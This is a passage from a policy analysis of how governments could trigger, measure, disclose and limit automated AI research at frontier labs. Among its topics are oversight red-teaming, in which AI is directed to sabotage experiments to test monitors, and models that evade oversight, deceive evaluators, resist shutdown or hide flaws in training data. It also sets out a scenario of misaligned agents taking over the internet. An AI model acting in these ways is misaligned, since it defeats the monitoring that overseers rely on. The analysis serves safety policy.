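Paragraph (4) could become a loophole, because a developer can turn almost any design choice into a number. A search over "settings" might choose among a thousand different network designs. Paragraph (2) depends on intent, so a company could call its experiments exploratory and decide later to use the results. The clause also needs a definition of "frontier model", which brings back the problems with compute and capability thresholds.

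The clause may also be too broad for some purposes. Under a strict interpretation, an engineer who accepts a single code suggestion without reading it has allowed automated AI research to take place. At a company where AI writes most of the code, this could happen many times a day. Such breadth may be acceptable if the only consequence is a log entry. A law with criminal penalties would need a narrower definition, perhaps only paragraph (1)(a) with a minimum amount of compute or number of agents.

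## Choosing what triggers the rule and how to measure it

Besides defining the work it covers, a rule needs a trigger that determines when its duties begin. A duty to keep records can begin as soon as a developer uses research agents. Closer supervision or a limit on speed needs a trigger that measures how far automation has gone. The table compares five candidates for this trigger.

| Trigger | Who holds the data | How a company could game it | Early or late warning |
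|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | The developer, and outside testers who have access | Test the model with poor tools or little time | Early, until models reach the top of the test |
| Share of research done by AI | The developer | Record token approvals as human work | Fairly early, but a poor guide to speed |
| Speed-up of research | The developer; outsiders can estimate it from released models | Choose a flattering baseline or benchmark | Late, unless it rests on forecasts |
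| Compute spent on AI-run experiments | The developer and its cloud providers | Label research as customer service | Early |
| Gap between internal and public models | The developer | Delay testing the internal model | Early, if testing is prompt |

### Scores on research tasks

Outsiders can run tests, and a rising score can give a warning before staff hand much research over to a model. But models outgrow the tests. CORE-Bench asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's existing tasks can measure. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also hit their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk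 Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blogger's reading of the company's report.

Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, a trigger based on that score covers all of them and no longer distinguishes one company from another. A law can let an agency replace the tests, but someone has to write harder ones, and if a test consists of week-long research projects, measuring how well skilled people do on it takes weeks.

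### The share of work that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own development work: how much of the research and development AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company measured AI's share of the work on Epoch AI's automation scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield 2026) reports that in August 26 percent of the work was at the level where Claude "leads" and more than 90 percent was at "AI collaborates" or higher, which puts nearly two-thirds at "collaborates", one step below "leads".

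At the "leads" level, a person still supervises the work and approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do both without understanding the work. For lawmakers worried mainly about lost oversight, the step from "collaborates" to "leads" matters more than the total amount of AI involvement, which is already close to its maximum.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI instead reports how often its agents succeed at their tasks and how often people have to step in, sorted by the estimated length of the task.

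A success rate measures the share of assigned tasks that agents finish, not the share of OpenAI's research they do, so it depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. Suppose staff give agents 100 tasks and the agents finish 50. Six months later the agents are better, so staff give them 200 tasks, many of them harder, and the agents finish 100. The success rate is still 50%, but the agents do twice as much. A company near a legal limit could also lower its rate by giving its agents tasks they have no chance of finishing.

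Anthropic's comparable figure is its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. Neither company's success rate could serve as a legal trigger unless someone outside the company fixed the mix of tasks and checked the judging.

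A share of work is easier to audit. An inspector could draw a random sample of finished research tasks and rate each one on Epoch's scale. With a sample of 400 and a true share of 26 percent, the estimate would usually fall within about four points of the true share, if the raters agreed with one another. The law would have to state the unit of work. If it counts tasks, a company can lower the measured AI share by splitting the work that people do into many small tasks. Counting the hours a person would have needed avoids this but requires an estimate for every task.

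*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues earlier in 2026, proposes tracking several metrics at once. Some concern the extent of automation: how AI systems score on research tasks, how researchers spend their time, how productive staff believe they are, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than salaries. If a company's spending on computing rises while its payroll stays flat, it may be replacing people's work with AI, but it may also just be running larger experiments. Another metric, the compute needed to reach a given capability, concerns automation's effect on AI progress.

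Their metrics for oversight fit a rule about lost control better than any measure of speed does. In "oversight red-teaming", a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments or otherwise subvert its research, and counts how often its actual monitoring catches the attempt. A company that stages 20 attempts and catches them all can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a miss rate above about 14 percent. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent would take about 300 attempts, all caught. In an "oversight effectiveness retrospective", the company takes the defects it has found, looks up how much human and automated review each one received, and records how long the serious ones went unnoticed. This metric gives late warning because the company can count a defect only after finding it.

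Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics has a threshold for what counts as too high, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value that would trigger limits. They would rather test whether the people responsible for the work understand it.

### Why a share of work is not a speed

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of a company's work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does the same for 90 percent of the work, the overall speed-up is 5.3 times. The table gives the overall speed-up for other combinations of the share of work affected and how much faster AI makes it.

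| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Doing 90 percent of the work twice as fast speeds up the whole by the same amount as doing half of it ten times as fast. An official who knew only the share of work that AI speeds up could not tell a modest gain from a large one. The 26 percent of work that Claude leads could by itself make the company at most 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the rest, and if 90 percent of all the work went three times as fast, the company would go 2.5 times as fast.

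The calculation also requires measuring the share by how long the work used to take, which counts of code don't show. METR's Thomas Kwa found that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is consistent with two different situations. Coding may have become more than twenty times faster while the extra code adds little value, or the speed-up may be much smaller and the extra code more valuable. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

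Time saved can mislead in the same way. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's service, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of a person's time. Staff surveys can have the same problem unless they cover only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, as Anthropic's March poll did.

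Faster research doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency gains in one. Research agents mostly affect efficiency, so they would have to triple the pace of efficiency gains to double the overall rate of progress.

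A trigger based on progress itself avoids this guesswork because it measures how fast models improve rather than how hard anyone works. But it needs a baseline and a way to tell what caused any acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than automated research. A rule triggered by any acceleration would have taken effect because of a new training method that people may have found without AI's help.

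### Compute and unreleased models

Companies commit compute before they see the results, so a trigger based on it can give early warning. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Cloud providers keep their own records of compute use, which could expose a false total reported by a company.

The total alone does not show whether people or agents choose the experiments, so developers would have to label each job as started by a person or an agent. Their scheduling software could do this automatically. They would also have to count the computing that agents use to think, since an agent can plan for hours before it runs anything.

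A trigger set as a share of all the computing a company does would be easy to escape. If AI-run experiments use 20 of a company's 100 units of computing and the company doubles the other 80, the share drops from 20 percent to 11 even though the research hasn't changed. An absolute amount doesn't have this weakness, but it goes out of date as experiments come to need less computing. A sensible rule would use an absolute amount that is reviewed often.

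The gap between internal and public models is the measure that most closely matches the fear that companies will hold secret capabilities. It also affects every other measurement. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but the acceleration is hard to dispute once the unreleased models are included.

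However, using the gap as a trigger can penalize companies for being cautious. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause widens the gap even if research slows down. A company could avoid the duties by releasing a risky model sooner, which is the opposite of what lawmakers want. The gap is better suited to triggering a confidential report to the government than to triggering a limit.

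### The thresholds that companies have set themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework with a threshold for AI research. The thresholds measure different things, and crossing them has very different consequences.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. The doubling is measured against both the rate the company would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial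 part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. The policy has a longer list of measures for the whole industry, including protection of model weights against well-resourced state attackers and a strong argument that no insider could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

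OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High requires stronger security, and at Critical OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

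Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level applies when AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The automation level applies when a model could fully replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. At both levels, the framework calls for a review of the safety case before large-scale deployment, including deployment inside the company. It also calls for tighter security at both levels, with more for automation.

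A company that doubled its pace of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level but be far from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold gain. That level is the only AI-research threshold in the three frameworks that triggers a halt. A law requiring each company to follow its own framework would set different rules for each of them.

### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

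Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in making unilateral promises while competitors moved ahead quickly. By the time the threshold for AI research seemed within reach, the policy no longer required Anthropic to stop training a model that crossed it.

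In August Anthropic published a risk report that covered its models up to 15 July. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

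METR was able to read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Even so, one set of figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and it was misleading to describe this to the public as "less than two".

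On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

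Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the period from March 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

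METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add, AI supplied roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The evidence mostly concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

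Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality.

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what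 it had observed from current ones.

One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports a model's tests and risks) had said that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's future pace, but they may have different consequences. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, that requirement may not yet apply. A statute should state whether its threshold applies to individual models or to the developer as a whole.

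The prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The public learned of the crossing because securities law protects investors. A company with no plan to sell shares could have kept the same decision private.

The consequences so far include both planned work and new steps. Anthropic had already completed one measure from the policy, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the system on 6 October, after comparing it with what outsiders had found in its bug bounties. After the announcement, on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said that training of the next generation of models would start in January instead of November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips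 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that more than 100 further staff were moving to safety work and that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

The policy did not require the delay or the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as voluntary first steps towards legislation that Amodei would like Congress to pass. The threshold may have influenced the timing, but no rule connected the two, and Anthropic could reverse the steps without breaking its policy.

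Mowshowitz predicted in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a company whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. Anthropic did neither, and it announced the crossing based on a forecast instead of waiting for more data. But nearly four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, and 10 November. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it may not help in such a case because Anthropic's policy leaves compliance with that law to separate documents.

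### Can a red line be made concrete?

Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey in which Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers about these questions. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. But they were sceptical that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

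The events at Anthropic support this in part. A score on a research test is concrete, but models can reach it without an explosion following. "Dramatic acceleration" is much closer to the danger, but two groups of experts with access to the private data could not agree whether it had happened. They disagreed about whether the pace had slightly more or slightly less than doubled, so a duty that began at, say, one and a half times the old pace would have been much easier to apply.

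In its policy, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger lighter versions of its safeguards. There is also a political argument for concrete thresholds. Fist and colleagues write in their IFP report that some disagreements over slowing AI research come from different predictions about how far automation can go. Someone who doesn't expect a great acceleration gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if one occurs.

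The law also has to say how certain officials must be that a trigger has been met. For example, the trigger might be a doubling, and METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the government must prove a doubling, the duty does not begin, because the whole interval would have to be above two. If the best estimate decides, the duty still does not begin. If the company must show that its pace has not doubled, the duty begins, because the interval includes values above two. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the number in the statute. It would be reasonable to put the burden on the company for reporting and supervision, since it holds the data, and on the government for a limit that halts work.

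The trigger should also include developers' expectations, because a rule that waits for benchmark trends will always take effect after the research that produced them. Since outsiders cannot otherwise test a forecast, a developer could file one with the regulator before it trains a model, and the regulator could compare it with the results. A company that repeatedly forecast less acceleration than it achieved would lose the right to rely on its own estimates.

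A rule can combine several measures. Suppose a regulator watches three indicators, such as the share of work that AI leads, the compute spent on AI-run experiments and the pace of progress, and each gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quarters and detects a real danger 60 percent of the time. If the indicators are independent and the regulator acts on any one alarm, it detects 94 percent of real dangers but has a false alarm in 27 percent of quarters. If it requires alarms from at least two, it detects 65 percent, with false alarms in about 3 percent of quarters. Real indicators would overlap, and a company that misreports one may misreport them all, so the true figures would be worse. Still, one alarm could be enough to start an inquiry, which does little harm if it finds nothing, while a limit on research could require two.

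## Requiring disclosure and human understanding

The mildest rules on AI-assisted development let the work continue unless someone finds a problem. A developer might have to report risks and accidents to the government, or show that its staff still understand what their AI systems produce. These rules do less harm than a limit if the danger turns out to be small, so lawmakers can justify them on weaker evidence.

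### Three bills in Congress

Three bills in the US Congress deal with disclosure. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who discloses | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Commerce Department, in confidence | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Commerce Department, in confidence | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
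| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, stolen weights, near misses | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | Within 7 days |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors, if they choose | Security lapses, violations of federal law, serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | At any time |

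The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had listed no further action by early September. The AI Incident Reporting Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June. The whistleblower bill dates from May 2025 and was still in a Senate committee this July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

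Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with this Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, and a technology coalition is already asking the new Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, which may help its chances in the new Congress.

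### Reports on internal use and incidents

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. As under the state laws, a quarterly summary could therefore omit a sharp rise in automated research. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every large developer's risk framework, and could probably use this power to make the frameworks cover automated research.

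The bill also requires developers to report more kinds of incidents than the state laws do. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of its four categories require no actual harm. One is "loss of control" of a model. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California officials decided was not reportable. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in a June draft.

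The bill would place lighter duties on some developers that matter for automated research. It counts a developer as large only if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded start-up that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would have to report incidents, but not the risks of internal use. Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold, but they could not lower it as efficiency rises.

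If officials learn of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the June draft from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

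The clause on AI research in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers very little, but the bill's other clauses would be more useful. A developer would have to report a model that tried to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist being shut down, whatever work the model was doing, so a research agent that tampered with its own monitor would count. Developers would also have to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that were likely to happen and that only luck prevented.

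In return, the bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate the company that filed it or to take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This should make companies more candid, but it could also stop a report of rapid automation from triggering a limit on the company's research. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, so the strength of this protection would depend on how broadly courts read that exception. Moran thinks a separate reporting bill has better prospects than a broad one, according to PYMNTS.

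### Protecting employees who speak up

Company reports contain only what the company knows and is willing to admit. Employees may know more, but ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in 2024 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company.

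Sen. Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would also cover legal but dangerous conduct, by protecting people who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would not protect people who go to the press.

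The word "specific" could be a problem for someone worried about automated research. An engineer who notices that nobody can explain the team's training code may not be able to name a particular danger. But the bill also protects reports of any violation of federal law on AI. If another statute required people to review that code, the engineer could report the missing review without predicting what harm would follow.

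### Which information should be compulsory?

Incident reports say little about how much research a company has automated. In their Institute for Progress report, Fist and colleagues list five categories of information that would help the public and policymakers understand automated research:

- the science of AI in general, such as how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's capabilities;
- how good models are at AI research, from debugging code to setting a team's priorities;
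- each company's own automation, including how often people review each type of task and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed;
- how companies manage the risks of automated research, and any incidents it causes;
- the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave.

Fist and colleagues would have Congress require disclosure of only the last two. They would encourage companies to publish the rest voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described the design and training of GPT-3. Their brief argument for this division is that publishing most of the information would do little to change the balance between companies or between the US and China, but that details of some new breakthroughs matter to American strategic interests and may be unsuitable for publication.

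Commercial concerns are a good reason to keep breakthroughs secret, but a weaker reason to keep disclosure of automation data voluntary. Fist and colleagues themselves call a company's automation a matter of "extraordinary public interest" and think this outweighs commercial concerns. Voluntary disclosure also lets each company choose its own measure, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, so nobody can compare the companies.

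Congress could instead require companies to give standard figures to the government in confidence. In January 2024, the government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to collect such information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never finalized the rule.

Trade secrets can leak even from confidential reports. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and developers could remove trade secrets from anything they publish as long as the Commerce Department received the full version. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the risk and incident reports, which could put copies in dozens more offices. A leak would do less damage if the reports contained counts and rates instead of methods. A competitor would learn much less from the share of experiments that agents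 designed than from an account of what those experiments found.

Reports can also arrive too late. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months, so a quarterly summary could describe agents that the company has already replaced with much more capable ones. A law could also require reports after particular events, such as the first use of a new model in research. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others.

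### How a comprehension audit works

A company can report its automation accurately without anyone there understanding what its agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor would question the people responsible for a piece of research. If those people didn't understand it well enough, work on it would stop until they did.

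The auditors first need to know the company well, so they receive training similar to a new technical employee's and follow the company's experiments, code changes and plans for large training runs. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to accept could do this work.

The auditors then choose a contribution, such as a new data set, a change to the training method or the conclusions of an experiment. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if AI did nearly everything.

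Auditors can choose contributions that look important or poorly supervised, but they should also pick some at random to measure how common failures are. If staff don't understand a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of these failures. If staff don't understand one in twenty, auditors need 90 random audits for the same chance.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. They spend up to about ninety minutes asking what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

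How much they need to know depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding:** the design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed.
- **Familiarity:** the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding:** the inner workings of the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour, which nobody in the industry can fully explain.

No single person has to know everything, but for every important aspect at least one person must be able to answer.

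Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented team whose program tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, and a reviewer approved every change. The team leader explains the design well but, when asked what happens if a run stops early, wrongly says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a model from an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

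The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass that requires improvements by a deadline, and a failure. A team fails if it has even one critical gap in knowledge. The team can correct a draft of the auditors' report and then appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator if the law required the audits. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new meeting. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

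After a failure, the team pauses development of the contribution, and the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on it. Work resumes once the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, a whole department can lose its permission to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

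Such a halt could be very expensive. If the failed contribution is a grading program that a company uses throughout post-training, the halt could delay every model the company is working on. Auditors would then be under pressure to be lenient, especially if they depended on the company for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest requiring outside audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor.

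Unsound research can still pass an audit. In another invented case, an engineer discards a strange test result on weak grounds but passes because she can explain what she did and admits what she doesn't know. A team could also understand its method thoroughly and still miss a flaw that a model had hidden in the training data.

### Evidence from open-source projects

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. To find out whether people are paying less attention to code, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and checked whether a person other than the author had reviewed them.

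By the second quarter of 2026, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code than in early 2024.

The share of pull requests that people reviewed held steady at about 80 percent where there was no sign of AI. Where there were signs of AI, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears if the analysis gives more weight to projects with more contributors. For the busiest accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share reviewed fell from about half to less than 30 percent. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, without checking whether they used AI.

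The clearest change was a drop in reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the others.

Reviewers may have been working as much as before. If they wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would fall to about 35 percent of its earlier level, close to the figure for AI-assisted work. The totals also include automatically generated files, which seldom need comments. Still, each line is getting less human attention, which is the problem the audits are meant to address.

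The data provide much less evidence about understanding, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, or comment on its style without understanding what it does. Public projects may also differ from the private work of frontier companies. A pilot inside one of those companies would be better evidence, and Bodkin and colleagues have designed one with 22 audits over three months. Two auditors would separately grade each team, with a target of at least 90 percent agreement. But if the auditors found no gaps in knowledge, the pilot could not show whether staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

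### Human understanding as a bottleneck

One objection to comprehension audits is that AI systems could check the work instead. They can read far more code than people can, and Anthropic already has Claude review every change. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for people, at least until someone shows it is reliable enough.

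If people must understand the work, they may become the bottleneck in AI development. The audits themselves take little of the company's staff time. The pilot would need about 1,000 hours from auditors but only about 150 from its staff, not counting the time spent training the auditors and giving them access.

These figures leave out the much longer time staff would need to understand the work well enough to pass. Since the auditors could choose any contribution, staff would have to understand all of them. Suppose this takes a tenth of the time that a project used to take, and AI can't shorten it. By Amdahl's law, the project could then never go more than ten times as fast as before, however good the agents became.

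Lawmakers who fear losing oversight may find such a delay acceptable, because it would slow only work that people do not yet understand. They could shorten the delay by limiting audits to work that can pass flaws to the next model or weaken supervision, such as training data, grading programs and the code that monitors agents. Companies could then let agents work more freely on everything else.

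## Limiting how fast AI may be used to improve AI

A speed limit would slow AI-assisted development even when everyone involved understands it, whereas comprehension audits would slow only the work that people do not understand. The aim is to give safety research, defences and lawmakers time to catch up. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack measures that supporters do not want and supporters claim benefits that would not follow.

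Some proposals are specific enough to judge. Three are in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in August 2026. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period. The danger threshold comes from a report by Fist and colleagues for the Institute for Progress.

| Limit | What it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute quotas: at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | The chips left for capability research | The amount left over grows with the company's total |
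| Model-age limit: nine months | Which AI systems may help with AI research | Someone must decide which uses count as AI research |
| Waiting period: 60 to 90 days by law, 14 days in Anthropic's trial | The newest model's part in research | Research continues with the previous model |
| Risk ceiling: about 1 percent a month | Assessors' estimate of the danger | Nobody can yet make that estimate reliably |
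| Danger threshold that redirects resources | Companies' incentives once automation has gone far enough | It does nothing until officials agree that a company has crossed it |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained in September why he had come to favour a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

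In his view, calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of the time. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Several of the proposed limits would provide much less time than that.

### Quotas on computing power

An AI company uses its computing power to run finished models for customers, train new models and test research ideas. The AI Futures Project proposes reserving at least 70 percent of that computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. This would leave only 5 percent for making models more capable, but the company could still earn money from its existing models.

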